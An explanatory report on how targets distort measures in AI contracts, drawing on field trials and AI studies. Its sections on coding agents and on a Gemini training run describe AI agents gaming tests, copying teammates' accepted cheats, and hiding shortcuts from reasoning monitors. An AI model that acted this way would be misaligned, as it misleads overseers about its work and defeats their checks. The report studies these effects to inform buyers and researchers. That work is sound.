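A score can mislead even if no test questions have leaked, because it depends on what counts as a success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on single tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

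Part of that fall is simple arithmetic. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and errors are independent, four answers in a row are all right only 88.5% of the time. All five models would meet a contractual target of 95% for single answers, but a buyer who needs consistent answers would still not get them for about one family in seven.

These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the Google researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, so a buyer who only needs text may see far fewer failures.

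Models can also differ more in how consistently they answer correctly than in their average accuracy. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, ran each model three times on 226 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 89% of single runs and got 85% of the questions right all three times. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 62% and 41%.

### Why the results differ

The ImageNet pictures and the GSM8k problems had both been public for years, yet only the language models showed clear overfitting, probably because they could train on web pages containing the test questions and solutions. Image researchers normally trained on a fixed set of pictures and learned about the test only through their scores, which reveal very little about the answers. Recht and colleagues suggest that this left too few possible models for much overfitting.

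This also explains how Kaggle's competitors could submit thousands of entries without much harm. Roelofs and colleagues doubt that limiting the number of attempts makes results more reliable. Their conclusion holds when the test is large and competitors are mostly trying to solve the problem. The number of attempts matters a great deal when the test is small or someone is working on the score itself, as the Higgs contest showed.

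Fresh questions don't help if the developer can choose which result to report. On Kaggle, the organisers decide in advance that the private score determines the winner. On the Arena, a company could see the scores before deciding which version to release. New questions can also be of a predictable kind. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit the formats and subjects popular with the Arena's visitors.

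### How a buyer's acceptance test compares

None of these studies involved a contract. The developers were competing for prizes, publications or attention, so the results show what can happen to a test score but not how often vendors let it happen.

A hospital's acceptance test is safer than a public benchmark in one respect, because patient records aren't normally on the internet for a model to learn from. This protection is weaker when the model runs on the vendor's computers, since every test then sends the cases to the vendor. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with GSM1k, because they had to send the questions to companies to test their commercial models. They held back a few extra questions in case the rest leaked. A buyer can also hold back some cases, or use new ones for each test.

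In other respects the acceptance test looks more like the bad cases. It may contain a few hundred patients rather than 10,000, like the Kaggle competitions that went wrong. Under the British guidance the supplier normally runs the tests, so it may be able to try many versions in private and present the best one, as companies could on the Arena. A buyer could copy the Arena's remedies by treating the first score as provisional until new cases confirm it and requiring that the tested version be the one in service.

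Outsiders are also less likely to check a vendor's results. Researchers re-test famous benchmarks because thousands of people rely on them, and GSM1k cost about $180,000 to build. Few hospitals would spend that much to check one contract, and nobody else has the records needed to do it.

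## Experiments that set a target or change who checks it

A randomised trial can show whether rewarding a score caused a gap between the score and real ability, whereas a re-test can only reveal the gap. Researchers randomly choose which people or firms will face a target, so any later difference between the groups must come from the target or from chance. Two such trials, on Kenyan schoolteachers and Indian pollution auditors, resemble the situation of a vendor under contract, although neither involves AI. Experiments on AI systems show how a model responds to a target when no company or contract is involved.

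### Teachers paid by exam results

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. In 1998 a Dutch charity chose half of the schools at random and offered their teachers prizes if pupils did well on the district's exams. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary, and 24 of the 50 schools won one. The programme ran for two years.

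A school can raise its average by keeping the weakest pupils away from the exam. To prevent this, the charity counted every pupil enrolled at the start and gave those who missed the exam a very low score. In most subjects this was 15 out of 100, less than a pupil would probably get by guessing. A contract for an AI system could do the same by counting every case the system skips as an error.

The table shows the differences between the prize schools and the others in the second year, when teachers understood the scheme better. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely pupils' scores vary, and a gain of 0.1 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the class to the 54th percentile.

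| Outcome | Did it count towards the prizes? | Difference in the prize schools |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | Yes | +0.22 SD |
| District exam, among pupils who sat it | Yes | +0.14 SD |
| The charity's own exam | No | −0.02 SD |
| Pupils sitting the district exam | Yes | +7.0 points |
| Extra sessions to prepare for exams | No | +7.4 points |
| Teachers present at school | No | +0.2 points |
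| Pupils given homework the day before | No | −0.8 points |

About two-thirds of the gain on the formula came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. Each extra pupil replaced an average score of about 13 with one of about 38. With a standard deviation of 12.2 points, seven extra pupils in a hundred added 0.07 × 25 / 12.2, or 0.14 SD. Drop-out rates didn't change, so these pupils would have been at school anyway. The charity's rule blocked one shortcut, but it also made raising exam attendance an easy way to gain points.

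The evidence on learning is weaker. The gain on the district exam is only marginally significant, and the difference between the effects on the two exams could be due to chance. The charity's exam was also mostly fill-in-the-blank that year, while the district's was multiple choice. But Glewwe and colleagues found other signs that teachers had coached pupils for the test. On the harder questions of the charity's English exam, pupils in the prize schools gained more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank ones, probably because their teachers had told them always to guess. After the prizes ended, the prize schools' advantage on the formula disappeared.

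Three-quarters of the teachers said they had set more homework because of the programme, but the pupils' answers showed no increase, so relying on the teachers' accounts would have misled the charity. One prize school colluded with the exam monitors to help pupils cheat, and the charity disqualified it for a year.

None of the unrewarded outcomes clearly got worse, which is consistent with the multitask model when tasks don't compete for effort. Targets for teachers can also produce broader gains. In a similar trial in India, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman found improvements on unfamiliar kinds of question and in subjects that earned no bonus.

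### Auditors paid by the plants they inspected

The Kenyan teachers didn't mark the exams that decided their prizes. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had more control, because they chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the state's pollution regulator took that control away.

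Under a system dating from 1996, factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, based on three visits. An auditor could lose its licence for filing false reports, and the regulator could close a factory that broke the pollution limits. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

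The researchers sent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places without warning. The legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 73% of factories were between 75% and 100% of the limit and 7% were above it. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

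A factory that wants to save money might clean its smoke just enough to comply, and its true readings would then cluster below the limit too. The engineers' readings didn't cluster there, so the cluster came from the reports. A buyer whose vendor reports 98.1% accuracy every month against a target of 98% can't tell from the reports alone whether the model is that accurate, but could check by measuring a sample again.

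The trial covered 473 factories and assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers re-checked a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
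4. In the second year, pay depended on agreement with the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some distortion remained, since they placed 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Several firms worked under both systems at once, and on average the same firm reported legal readings 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new system, so the improvement did not simply come from replacing worse auditors with better ones.

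A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that the factories with reformed audits also polluted less, by 0.21 SD on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty factories had a large influence on the estimate, which falls to 0.11 SD if the top 1% of readings are capped.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate readings therefore changed behaviour mainly at factories where a high reading was likely to bring a severe penalty.

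Because the four reforms were introduced together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but this compares time periods rather than randomly chosen groups. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have helped, since an unmonitored auditor could keep the money and carry on as before. They estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per factory and, very tentatively, its benefits at $7,300. Over a longer period, the auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers.

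### From factory auditors to AI vendors

A vendor that measures its own service level, as under the British template, has at least as strong a conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. A vendor that hires an evaluator to certify its model is in much the same position as the factories were. A purchasing agency could adapt all four reforms by assigning evaluators at random, paying them from a common fund, having other experts re-label one case in five, and paying more to evaluators whose labels prove accurate.

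Independent evaluation would probably help most against false figures. The Gujarat auditors appear to have invented readings, and a second measurement exposes that. But if the vendor in the hypothetical hospital contract raised its accuracy by moving the operating point, an independent evaluator would confirm the figure. The factories had fewer ways to improve their figures without reducing the harm, because the regulator measured the concentration of a pollutant, which was close to the harm it cared about.

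Checking many AI systems is also harder than checking a factory's emissions. Two engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, but doctors may disagree about a diagnosis, and the patients a model missed may never be diagnosed. Factories knew when an auditor would visit and could run their filters properly that day. A vendor could similarly prepare a special version of its model for an announced test. Unannounced re-checks on live cases would make this harder.

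The penalties also differ. A factory in Gujarat risked losing its electricity, whereas an AI vendor may lose a few percent of a monthly bill. A vendor may worry more about its reputation than about service credits, but the trial provides little evidence of how strong that worry would be, because Gujarat's audit market had rewarded auditors known for leniency.

### Training against a learned score

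Researchers can repeat an experiment on an AI system thousands of times and inspect every attempt. An early example is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. To measure what happens when this training goes too far, the three researchers used one large model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences.

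As they optimised answers for a small reward model, its score kept rising, while the score from the stand-in judge rose, peaked and then fell. One of their methods was simply to generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. For this method, the gain in true quality roughly followed

gain = d · (α − β·d),

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. Quality peaks at d = α/2β. Beyond d = α/β, the formula implies answers worse than the original ones, even though their measured score is higher than ever. A developer paid for quality would stop at the peak, but one paid for the score would have a reason to continue. Larger reward models delayed the decline. No human judged the answers in this experiment, so it shows how an imperfect copy of a judge fails and leaves out the judge's own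 mistakes.

### Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, usually have to pass automatic tests instead of earning a learned score. An agent can pass without solving the problem by writing code that simply returns the expected answers, changing the test file, or exploiting a flaw in the grading program. This is a form of Goodharting that AI researchers call reward hacking.

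Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that reward hacking spreads and is hard to remove. According to the review in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a model that learns it on one kind of task may go on to do it on unrelated ones. Bowen Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that a monitor could detect cheating by reading an agent's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the agents extensively, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it.

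Outsiders usually struggle to tell a shortcut from a clever solution. The ImpossibleBench benchmark avoids this problem by putting a wrong expected answer into one of the visible tests, so every correct program fails that test. The instructions forbid special treatment of test cases and tell the agent to stop and explain if it can't complete the task as specified, so an agent that passes all the tests has nearly always cheated.

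Vaid used these problems in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to read. The difference came largely from one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not receive it.

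This may be the paper's most interesting result for buyers, because the sentence works like a very short acceptance clause. Telling the agents what counted as a pass was enough to produce this result, with no promise of payment and the ban on cheating still in place.

Once the team's record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some problems may simply invite cheating, which would produce both a first cheat and many later ones. But cheating also rose sharply when Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats appeared in the record:

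| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. When shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This doesn't establish that a company's models are safe, since a separate 2026 study found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

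An accepted cheat can act as permission, but it also shows the next agent a method that works, and the experiments support both explanations. Approval mattered, because copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated, since rejecting a cheat doesn't remove the example. Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a teammate warned that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

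The cheating didn't always persist. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In a larger experiment with networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

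All of these tasks were programming problems that an agent couldn't pass honestly. The closest contractual equivalent is an accuracy threshold that no model can reach without cheating. In that case, the vendor ought to tell the buyer that the target is wrong. Agents would probably cheat less often if they could also pass by doing good work. The experiments didn't measure how often buyers set impossible targets.

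### A penalty that fell on the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

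During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer used to compute the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run.

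As a rough illustration, suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it discussed would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by 26%.

This resembles the causal kind of Goodhart's law. Mentions of shortcuts had been a useful sign of shortcuts until training acted on the mentions. A hospital would run a similar risk if it fined a vendor for every error the vendor reported, because reporting fewer errors is easier than making fewer. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models, but Baker and colleagues had already found the same pattern in a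 different company's agents.

### A trial with AI vendors

The trials on people and the experiments on AI both show that setting a target can make a measure diverge from the quality it stands for. The trials are closer to a contract in one respect, since the teachers competed for real prizes and the auditors depended on their clients for income. The shortcut is easier to identify in the AI experiments, because researchers can read every line of code an agent submits. But those experiments test how a model responds to a sentence in its instructions, which is different from how a company decides to treat a customer.

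The two could combine if a vendor told a coding agent to get a hospital's accuracy figure above 98% and the agent found a shortcut that no employee had asked for or noticed. None of these experiments shows how often this happens or whether a vendor's own checks would catch it.

A direct test would randomise the contracts themselves. Suppose a national health service is buying the blood-test model for 128 hospitals. It could proceed as follows:

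1. Assign 32 hospitals at random to each of four contracts. Two pay a flat fee and two pay in full only if accuracy reaches 98%. Under one contract of each kind the vendor measures accuracy, and under the other a randomly assigned evaluator does, with re-checks as in Gujarat.
2. Require vendors to deposit every alert setting, excluded case and model version with a third party, so that researchers can see what changed and when.
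3. Draw a random sample of patients at every hospital, including those without alerts, and have doctors diagnose them without seeing the model's output. Record treatments and later health as well.
4. Fix the analysis in advance and run the trial for at least two years, since the Kenyan teachers responded more strongly in the second.

If the accuracy target caused Goodharting, reported accuracy would rise more under that target than under the flat fee, without a matching improvement in the doctors' diagnoses. The deposited records would show whether vendors had changed the alert settings or excluded more patients. If independent measurement reduced the gap in reported accuracy but vendors still changed the alert settings, the buyer would need a better metric as well as a better auditor.

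Groups of 32 hospitals could detect only large effects. If vendors raised the alert score at 10% of hospitals with a flat fee and at 40% of those with an accuracy target, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Telling 10% from 20% would take about 200 hospitals per group. Both calculations treat hospitals as independent, which they wouldn't be if three vendors supplied them all.

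Having few vendors would also let researchers compare the same company's conduct under different contracts, as with the audit firms that worked under both systems in Gujarat. This would work well for alert settings and exclusions, which a vendor can choose separately for each hospital, but badly for retraining. A vendor that sends one model to every customer would carry the effects of the accuracy target into the flat-fee hospitals.

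An ethics committee might object to giving hospitals a contract that could reward missed diagnoses. The Gujarat trial improved a flawed system already in use for half the factories. A health service that already pays for accuracy could answer the objection in the same way, by moving a random half of its hospitals to a better contract.

Researchers could first try a cheaper version that would take weeks instead of years. They might hire 64 freelance engineers to each build a model from the same patient records, pay half of them a flat fee and the rest a bonus for accuracy, and then test all the models on what matters to patients. But freelancers hired for one job have little reputation to protect, so they might game the accuracy score more readily than an established vendor would.

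## How running services meet their service levels

Nobody has run such a trial on AI vendors, but there is evidence from services already in use. Engineers publish the formulas they use to judge a service, some vendors publish their billing rules, and researchers can buy access to a model and test what they get.

### Speed targets for language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and a chatbot usually displays each token as it arrives. Engineers therefore track several kinds of delay. The time to first token (TTFT) is how long the user waits for the answer to begin. The time between tokens (TBT) is the length of each later gap, and the time per output token (TPOT) is roughly the average of those gaps. A target for any of these delays is a service level objective (SLO), which becomes part of a service level agreement (SLA) when a contract sets consequences for missing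 it. For an interactive service running the open model GPT-OSS 120B, the industry group MLCommons (2026) sets limits of 2 seconds for the first token in 99% of requests and 15 milliseconds per token after that, or about 67 tokens a second.

A provider can meet a target for the gaps between tokens by delivering its answers later. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this the output delay trick in *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving*. Suppose no gap may exceed 100 milliseconds, and a server produces ten tokens at intervals of 20 milliseconds, then stalls for half a second while it starts work on another user's request. Sending each token immediately would break the limit during the stall, but the provider can meet it by holding the early tokens back and releasing one every 75 milliseconds.

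| Arrival time in milliseconds | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 10 | Token 11 | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent at once | 0 | 20 | 180 | 680 | 500 |
| Held back | 0 | 75 | 675 | 750 | 75 |

A server that would fail a limit on the gap between tokens can pass it by holding tokens back, although every token after the first then arrives later. Without the delay, a user who receives ten tokens quickly may not notice the stall that follows, because there is still text to read. Wang and colleagues tested this method on a small model, Qwen2-7B. The gaps shrank to a nearly constant length, but the server's total output and the time users spent waiting with nothing to read stayed the same.

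### Goodput and the late request

A server's throughput is its total output per second, however late that output arrives. Goodput counts only output from requests that met their targets. In the version Wang and colleagues write down, it is

goodput = (1/T) · Σ 1(request r met all its targets) · n_r,

where *T* is the length of the measurement period, n_r is the number of tokens in the answer to request *r*, and the middle term is 1 if the request met its targets and 0 otherwise. Many engineers leave out n_r and simply count requests.

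Under either version, a request that has missed its deadline adds nothing to goodput, so the server can raise goodput by abandoning it. Suppose a busy server can produce 1,000 tokens in ten seconds, and the first 100 go to a request that needs 200 and is already late. The others need 100 tokens each and are still on time. If the server finishes the late answer, it has room for eight of the others, and goodput is 80 tokens a second. If it drops the late answer, that user gets only half an answer, but the server has room for nine of the others and goodput rises to 90 tokens a second.

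The proposed replacement, smooth goodput, gives partial credit for late answers. It sets a deadline for each token according to how fast the user reads, and measures the longest time the user has to wait for text:

l_r = max over i of (t_i − V·i)

benefit of request r = n_r − α · f(l_r)

smooth goodput = (1/T) · Σ benefit of request r

Here t_i is when token *i* arrives and *V* is the time the user needs to read one token. (The paper calls *V* a speed, but the formula works only if *V* is a time.) The function *f* converts waiting into a penalty, and α weights that penalty and should be larger for services where speed matters more. Because the deadlines no longer depend on when the previous token arrived, a service gains nothing by holding tokens back.

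If the late user in the example waits 4 seconds, *f* is the waiting time in seconds, and α is 5, as the researchers set it, the late answer is worth 200 − 20 = 180 tokens. Finishing it then gives 98 tokens a second, compared with 90 for dropping it, provided that an abandoned answer earns nothing, a condition the formula doesn't include. If the half-finished answer earned credit for its 100 tokens, the two choices would tie, so a contract that used smooth goodput would need a separate rule for abandoned requests.

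Wang and colleagues show what the metrics reward but do not accuse any provider of using either trick. They consider delaying output inadvisable in practice. Still, a provider that automatically tunes its servers for goodput could end up dropping late requests without anyone deciding to.

### What serving benchmarks measure in 2026

Ordinary goodput is still widely used. NVIDIA's *Benchmark Goodput with AIPerf* defines it as completed requests per second that meet the targets. *SLO-Guard* (2026) weights each request by its tokens, as in the formula above, while *Deadline-Aware Adaptive Prefill Chunking for Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) counts requests, as NVIDIA does. The latter paper limits nearly the slowest gap between tokens in each answer, so holding tokens back could still help a server pass. A provider can also raise goodput by rejecting requests on arrival. *From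 Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of serving methods, lists this practice, called admission control, among the many possible causes of higher goodput.

Some benchmarks now include safeguards against misleading results. The test program for vLLM, a widely used serving system, reports failed requests separately from goodput, according to vLLM's documentation, so readers can see whether high goodput came with many failures. *When Does Decomposition Help?* (2026) rejects any run in which more than 1% of requests end in errors or delays keep growing. MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark from MLCommons (2026), plots total output against the speed each user gets at several levels of load. This lets buyers look up results for the load they expect and prevents vendors from presenting only their most flattering setting.

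A system can also get faster by giving worse answers. MLCommons' speed and accuracy tests for GPT-OSS 120B use different questions, so a company could otherwise configure its system for speed in one and accuracy in the other. To prevent this, MLCommons checks accuracy on a set of science questions while the system runs in its speed configuration, and requires the average answer length to stay within 10% of a reference system's. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* measures how fast and cheaply a system serves AI agents, but states that it doesn't grade whether an agent fixed the bug it was working on. A buyer that copied one of this benchmark's figures into a contract would need a second target for quality.

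### Paying for each resolved conversation

Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin that answers customers' questions, and it charges businesses $0.99 for each "resolution". Unusually, it publishes the rule for counting them. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, an Intercom help page, defines a resolution as confirmed if the customer says the answer helped, and as assumed if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, a resolution can be assumed after 24 hours without a reply from the customer.

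A customer who goes silent may be satisfied or may have given up, and the two look the same. Intercom acknowledges that it bills for a customer who is frustrated with Fin's answer and leaves. Suppose a shop has 1,000 conversations in a month. In 200 of them the customer confirms that the answer helped, in 400 the customer goes silent, and in 400 the customer asks for a person. The shop pays $0.99 for each of 600 resolutions, or $594. That is $0.99 per solved problem if all the silent customers got what they needed, but about $1.49 if half of them gave up, because only 400 problems were solved.

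Intercom's billing rules protect the buyer in several ways. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation, even in a later billing period. It doesn't charge if Fin only asked a clarifying question before the customer left, or if Fin detects frustration and hands the conversation to a person. Buyers can also look up every conversation they paid for. But when a customer stops replying, the transcript can't show whether they solved the problem, and the definition doesn't mention customers who give up on the chat and call instead.

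The protection for frustrated customers depends on how readily Fin detects frustration. This sensitivity can be adjusted, like the alert setting in the hospital example, and lowering it would raise Intercom's revenue. Nothing suggests that Intercom has done so, and buyers can add their own escalation rules.

Sher writes that Intercom never bills for a conversation in which the customer explicitly asks for a human. This is hard to reconcile with another rule on the same page, under which Intercom counts a conversation as resolved and charges for it when the customer asks for a human, Fin is set to collect information first, and the customer then stops replying.

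### The vendor's case and the customers' complaints

Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, published *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an interview with two Intercom managers. Aisling O'Reilly, the head of pricing, recalls that in early 2023 customers hesitated to pay for something that might not work. Charging only for results moved much of that risk to Intercom. Charging per employee would also have hurt Intercom, because a business with 1,000 service staff might need only 200 once Fin took over most of the work. O'Reilly adds that the whole company now focuses on raising resolution rates, because Intercom succeeds only when its users do.

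This argument is strong if a counted resolution is a solved problem. According to the interview's introduction, users pay only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, but Intercom's help pages contradict this. O'Reilly is more candid: the company relies on "basic rules" to track success, and O'Reilly expects AI to judge in future whether customers got what they needed.

In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (2025), a thread on Intercom's forum, a customer called bosbeest describes how the pricing gave the buyer a bad incentive. Bosbeest's company supplies photo equipment to busy venues such as theme parks, where a breakdown quickly costs money. When Fin gave a wrong answer, the company's staff stepped in before the venue had asked for a person, and Intercom counted the conversation as resolved by Fin and charged for it. To avoid the fee, staff would have had to watch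 a stressed customer work through useless instructions. During a server failure, the company paid about a dollar for each customer its staff told about the problem.

According to bosbeest, Intercom said the rule stops businesses from cheating by having staff interrupt every correct answer just before the customer confirms it. The concern is reasonable, but the rule also penalises honest staff for correcting a mistake. Another customer suggested leaving interrupted conversations unbilled and investigating only the accounts that interrupt unusually often. Intercom's support engineers first recommended better documentation, or switching Fin off during failures. One of them later agreed that stepping in should count as good judgement and passed the complaint on. Under the current help page, a conversation still counts as resolved when a colleague joins after an answer from Fin and the customer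 hasn't asked for more help.

The thread can't show how common the problem is, because people with complaints are more likely to post. Some other customers were satisfied, and one reported that confirmed resolutions rose from 15% to almost 30% after Fin began learning from past conversations. The pricing is meant to encourage this kind of improvement.

Other vendors have used different billing rules. Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, which avoids disputes over what counts as resolved, but means that customers also pay for failures. Zendesk has waited for a longer silence, 72 hours, before a language model checks whether the transcript shows a solved problem. This check can catch an obviously wrong answer, but it can't establish whether a silent customer's printer now works, and the vendor still runs it.

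No independent party seems to have surveyed silent customers about whether the agent solved their problem. A buyer could cheaply survey a random sample of them. With 200 replies, the buyer could estimate the share of false resolutions to within about seven percentage points, not counting any bias from customers who don't reply.

### Checking which model answers

Customers who buy access to a language model usually can't see which model produced an answer. The economic theory of hidden model choice explains why a provider might use a cheaper one, and several research teams have tested whether providers do. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers from commercial services with those from the original versions of four Llama models, which Meta lets anyone download. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 services gave measurably different answers.

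A difference in answers doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that an honest provider may run the right model on different software, which changes the answers slightly. A provider may also use quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory and computing time. Whether quantisation breaks a promise depends on what the provider told its customers.

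Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the detection methods on substitutions they had made themselves. Classifiers trained to tell original models from their quantised versions were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Quantisation barely changed most benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B, for example, fell from 78.2% to 77.8% on a general knowledge test. A customer with ordinary questions may lose little if the quantised model is this similar. But the smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a difficult mathematics test, so the loss depends on the task.

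A dishonest provider can also hide a larger change by using the cheaper model for only some of the requests. When 20% of the answers came from a quantised model, the statistical test that Cai and colleagues used detected the change no more often than it would have raised a false alarm. The provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The researchers consider the most robust remedy to be special hardware that certifies which program is running. In their trial, it reduced total output by less than 3% under heavy load, but providers have to agree to install it.

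### Audits since 2025

Later audits are cheaper and cover more services. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models to do trivial things, such as name a random number between 1 and 100. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each tends to repeat certain answers, so the answers form a kind of fingerprint. The whole study collected about 326,000 answers and cost $34.44.

Bruckner compared 34 pairs of fingerprints, each from the same model served by two different providers. In ten pairs, the fingerprints were further apart than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The paper describes this as a greater difference than two distinct models typically show, but this description is overstated because the typical distance between different models is much larger than this threshold. The versions of one small Llama model served by Cloudflare and Parasail did differ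 by more than the typical distance. Updated weights or openly announced quantisation could explain such cases, and the paper does not allege fraud.

The strongest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the original companies don't sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs and report finding 17 of them in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular services, and in 11 of the 24 cases the fingerprint matched a different model from the one advertised. In a controlled trial, the same method wrongly flagged only 3% of honest services, so false alarms would explain about one case at most.

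One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. On a set of hard science questions, the substitute scored 42.9%, close enough to the genuine model's 44.6% that a customer who accepted the service based on those questions would not have noticed the difference. On competition mathematics, it scored 3.3%, compared with the genuine model's 14.4%.

At all three resellers, the fingerprint matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but each answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for the official service. Either the fingerprint was wrong or something other than the model's identity lowered the scores, such as altered settings or cut-off replies. A contract that guaranteed only the model's name would not have protected this customer.

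The results don't cover official channels, which the study excluded, or establish what the operators intended. Most of the 17 services had no identifiable company behind them, so their customers had little chance of enforcing a contract.

By late 2026, a customer could run such a check for a few cents. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) detected most of the substitutions they staged among 16 models, using 250 short requests that cost $0.003 to $0.048. Their test can also raise an alarm when a reseller has only changed the settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tries to distinguish changed settings from a substituted model. Its audit flagged a different model in 78% of trials and a slight change in randomness in 8%, but it also flagged a change in how much reasoning the model did in 61%. According to the paper, an audit should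 ignore that kind of change, but a customer might want it flagged, since less reasoning can make the answers worse even when the model is the one advertised.

### Quality drops that providers explained

Anthropic deliberately changed the default effort setting of its programming tool, Claude Code, but in an earlier case it degraded its own service unintentionally. In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude models had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was saving on computing costs. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load and blamed three overlapping faults.

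One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed the load raised that to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault, caused by a change meant to make the servers run faster, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company had a strong commercial reason to detect the problem, but it still took weeks to understand the cause. A customer whose contract specified an accuracy figure might therefore have seen no breach. A fingerprint audit might not have helped either, because such audits compare a reseller with the official service, and the fault was in the official service. The explanation comes only from Anthropic, though it is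 detailed and admits embarrassing errors.

### Job-training agencies and the reporting date

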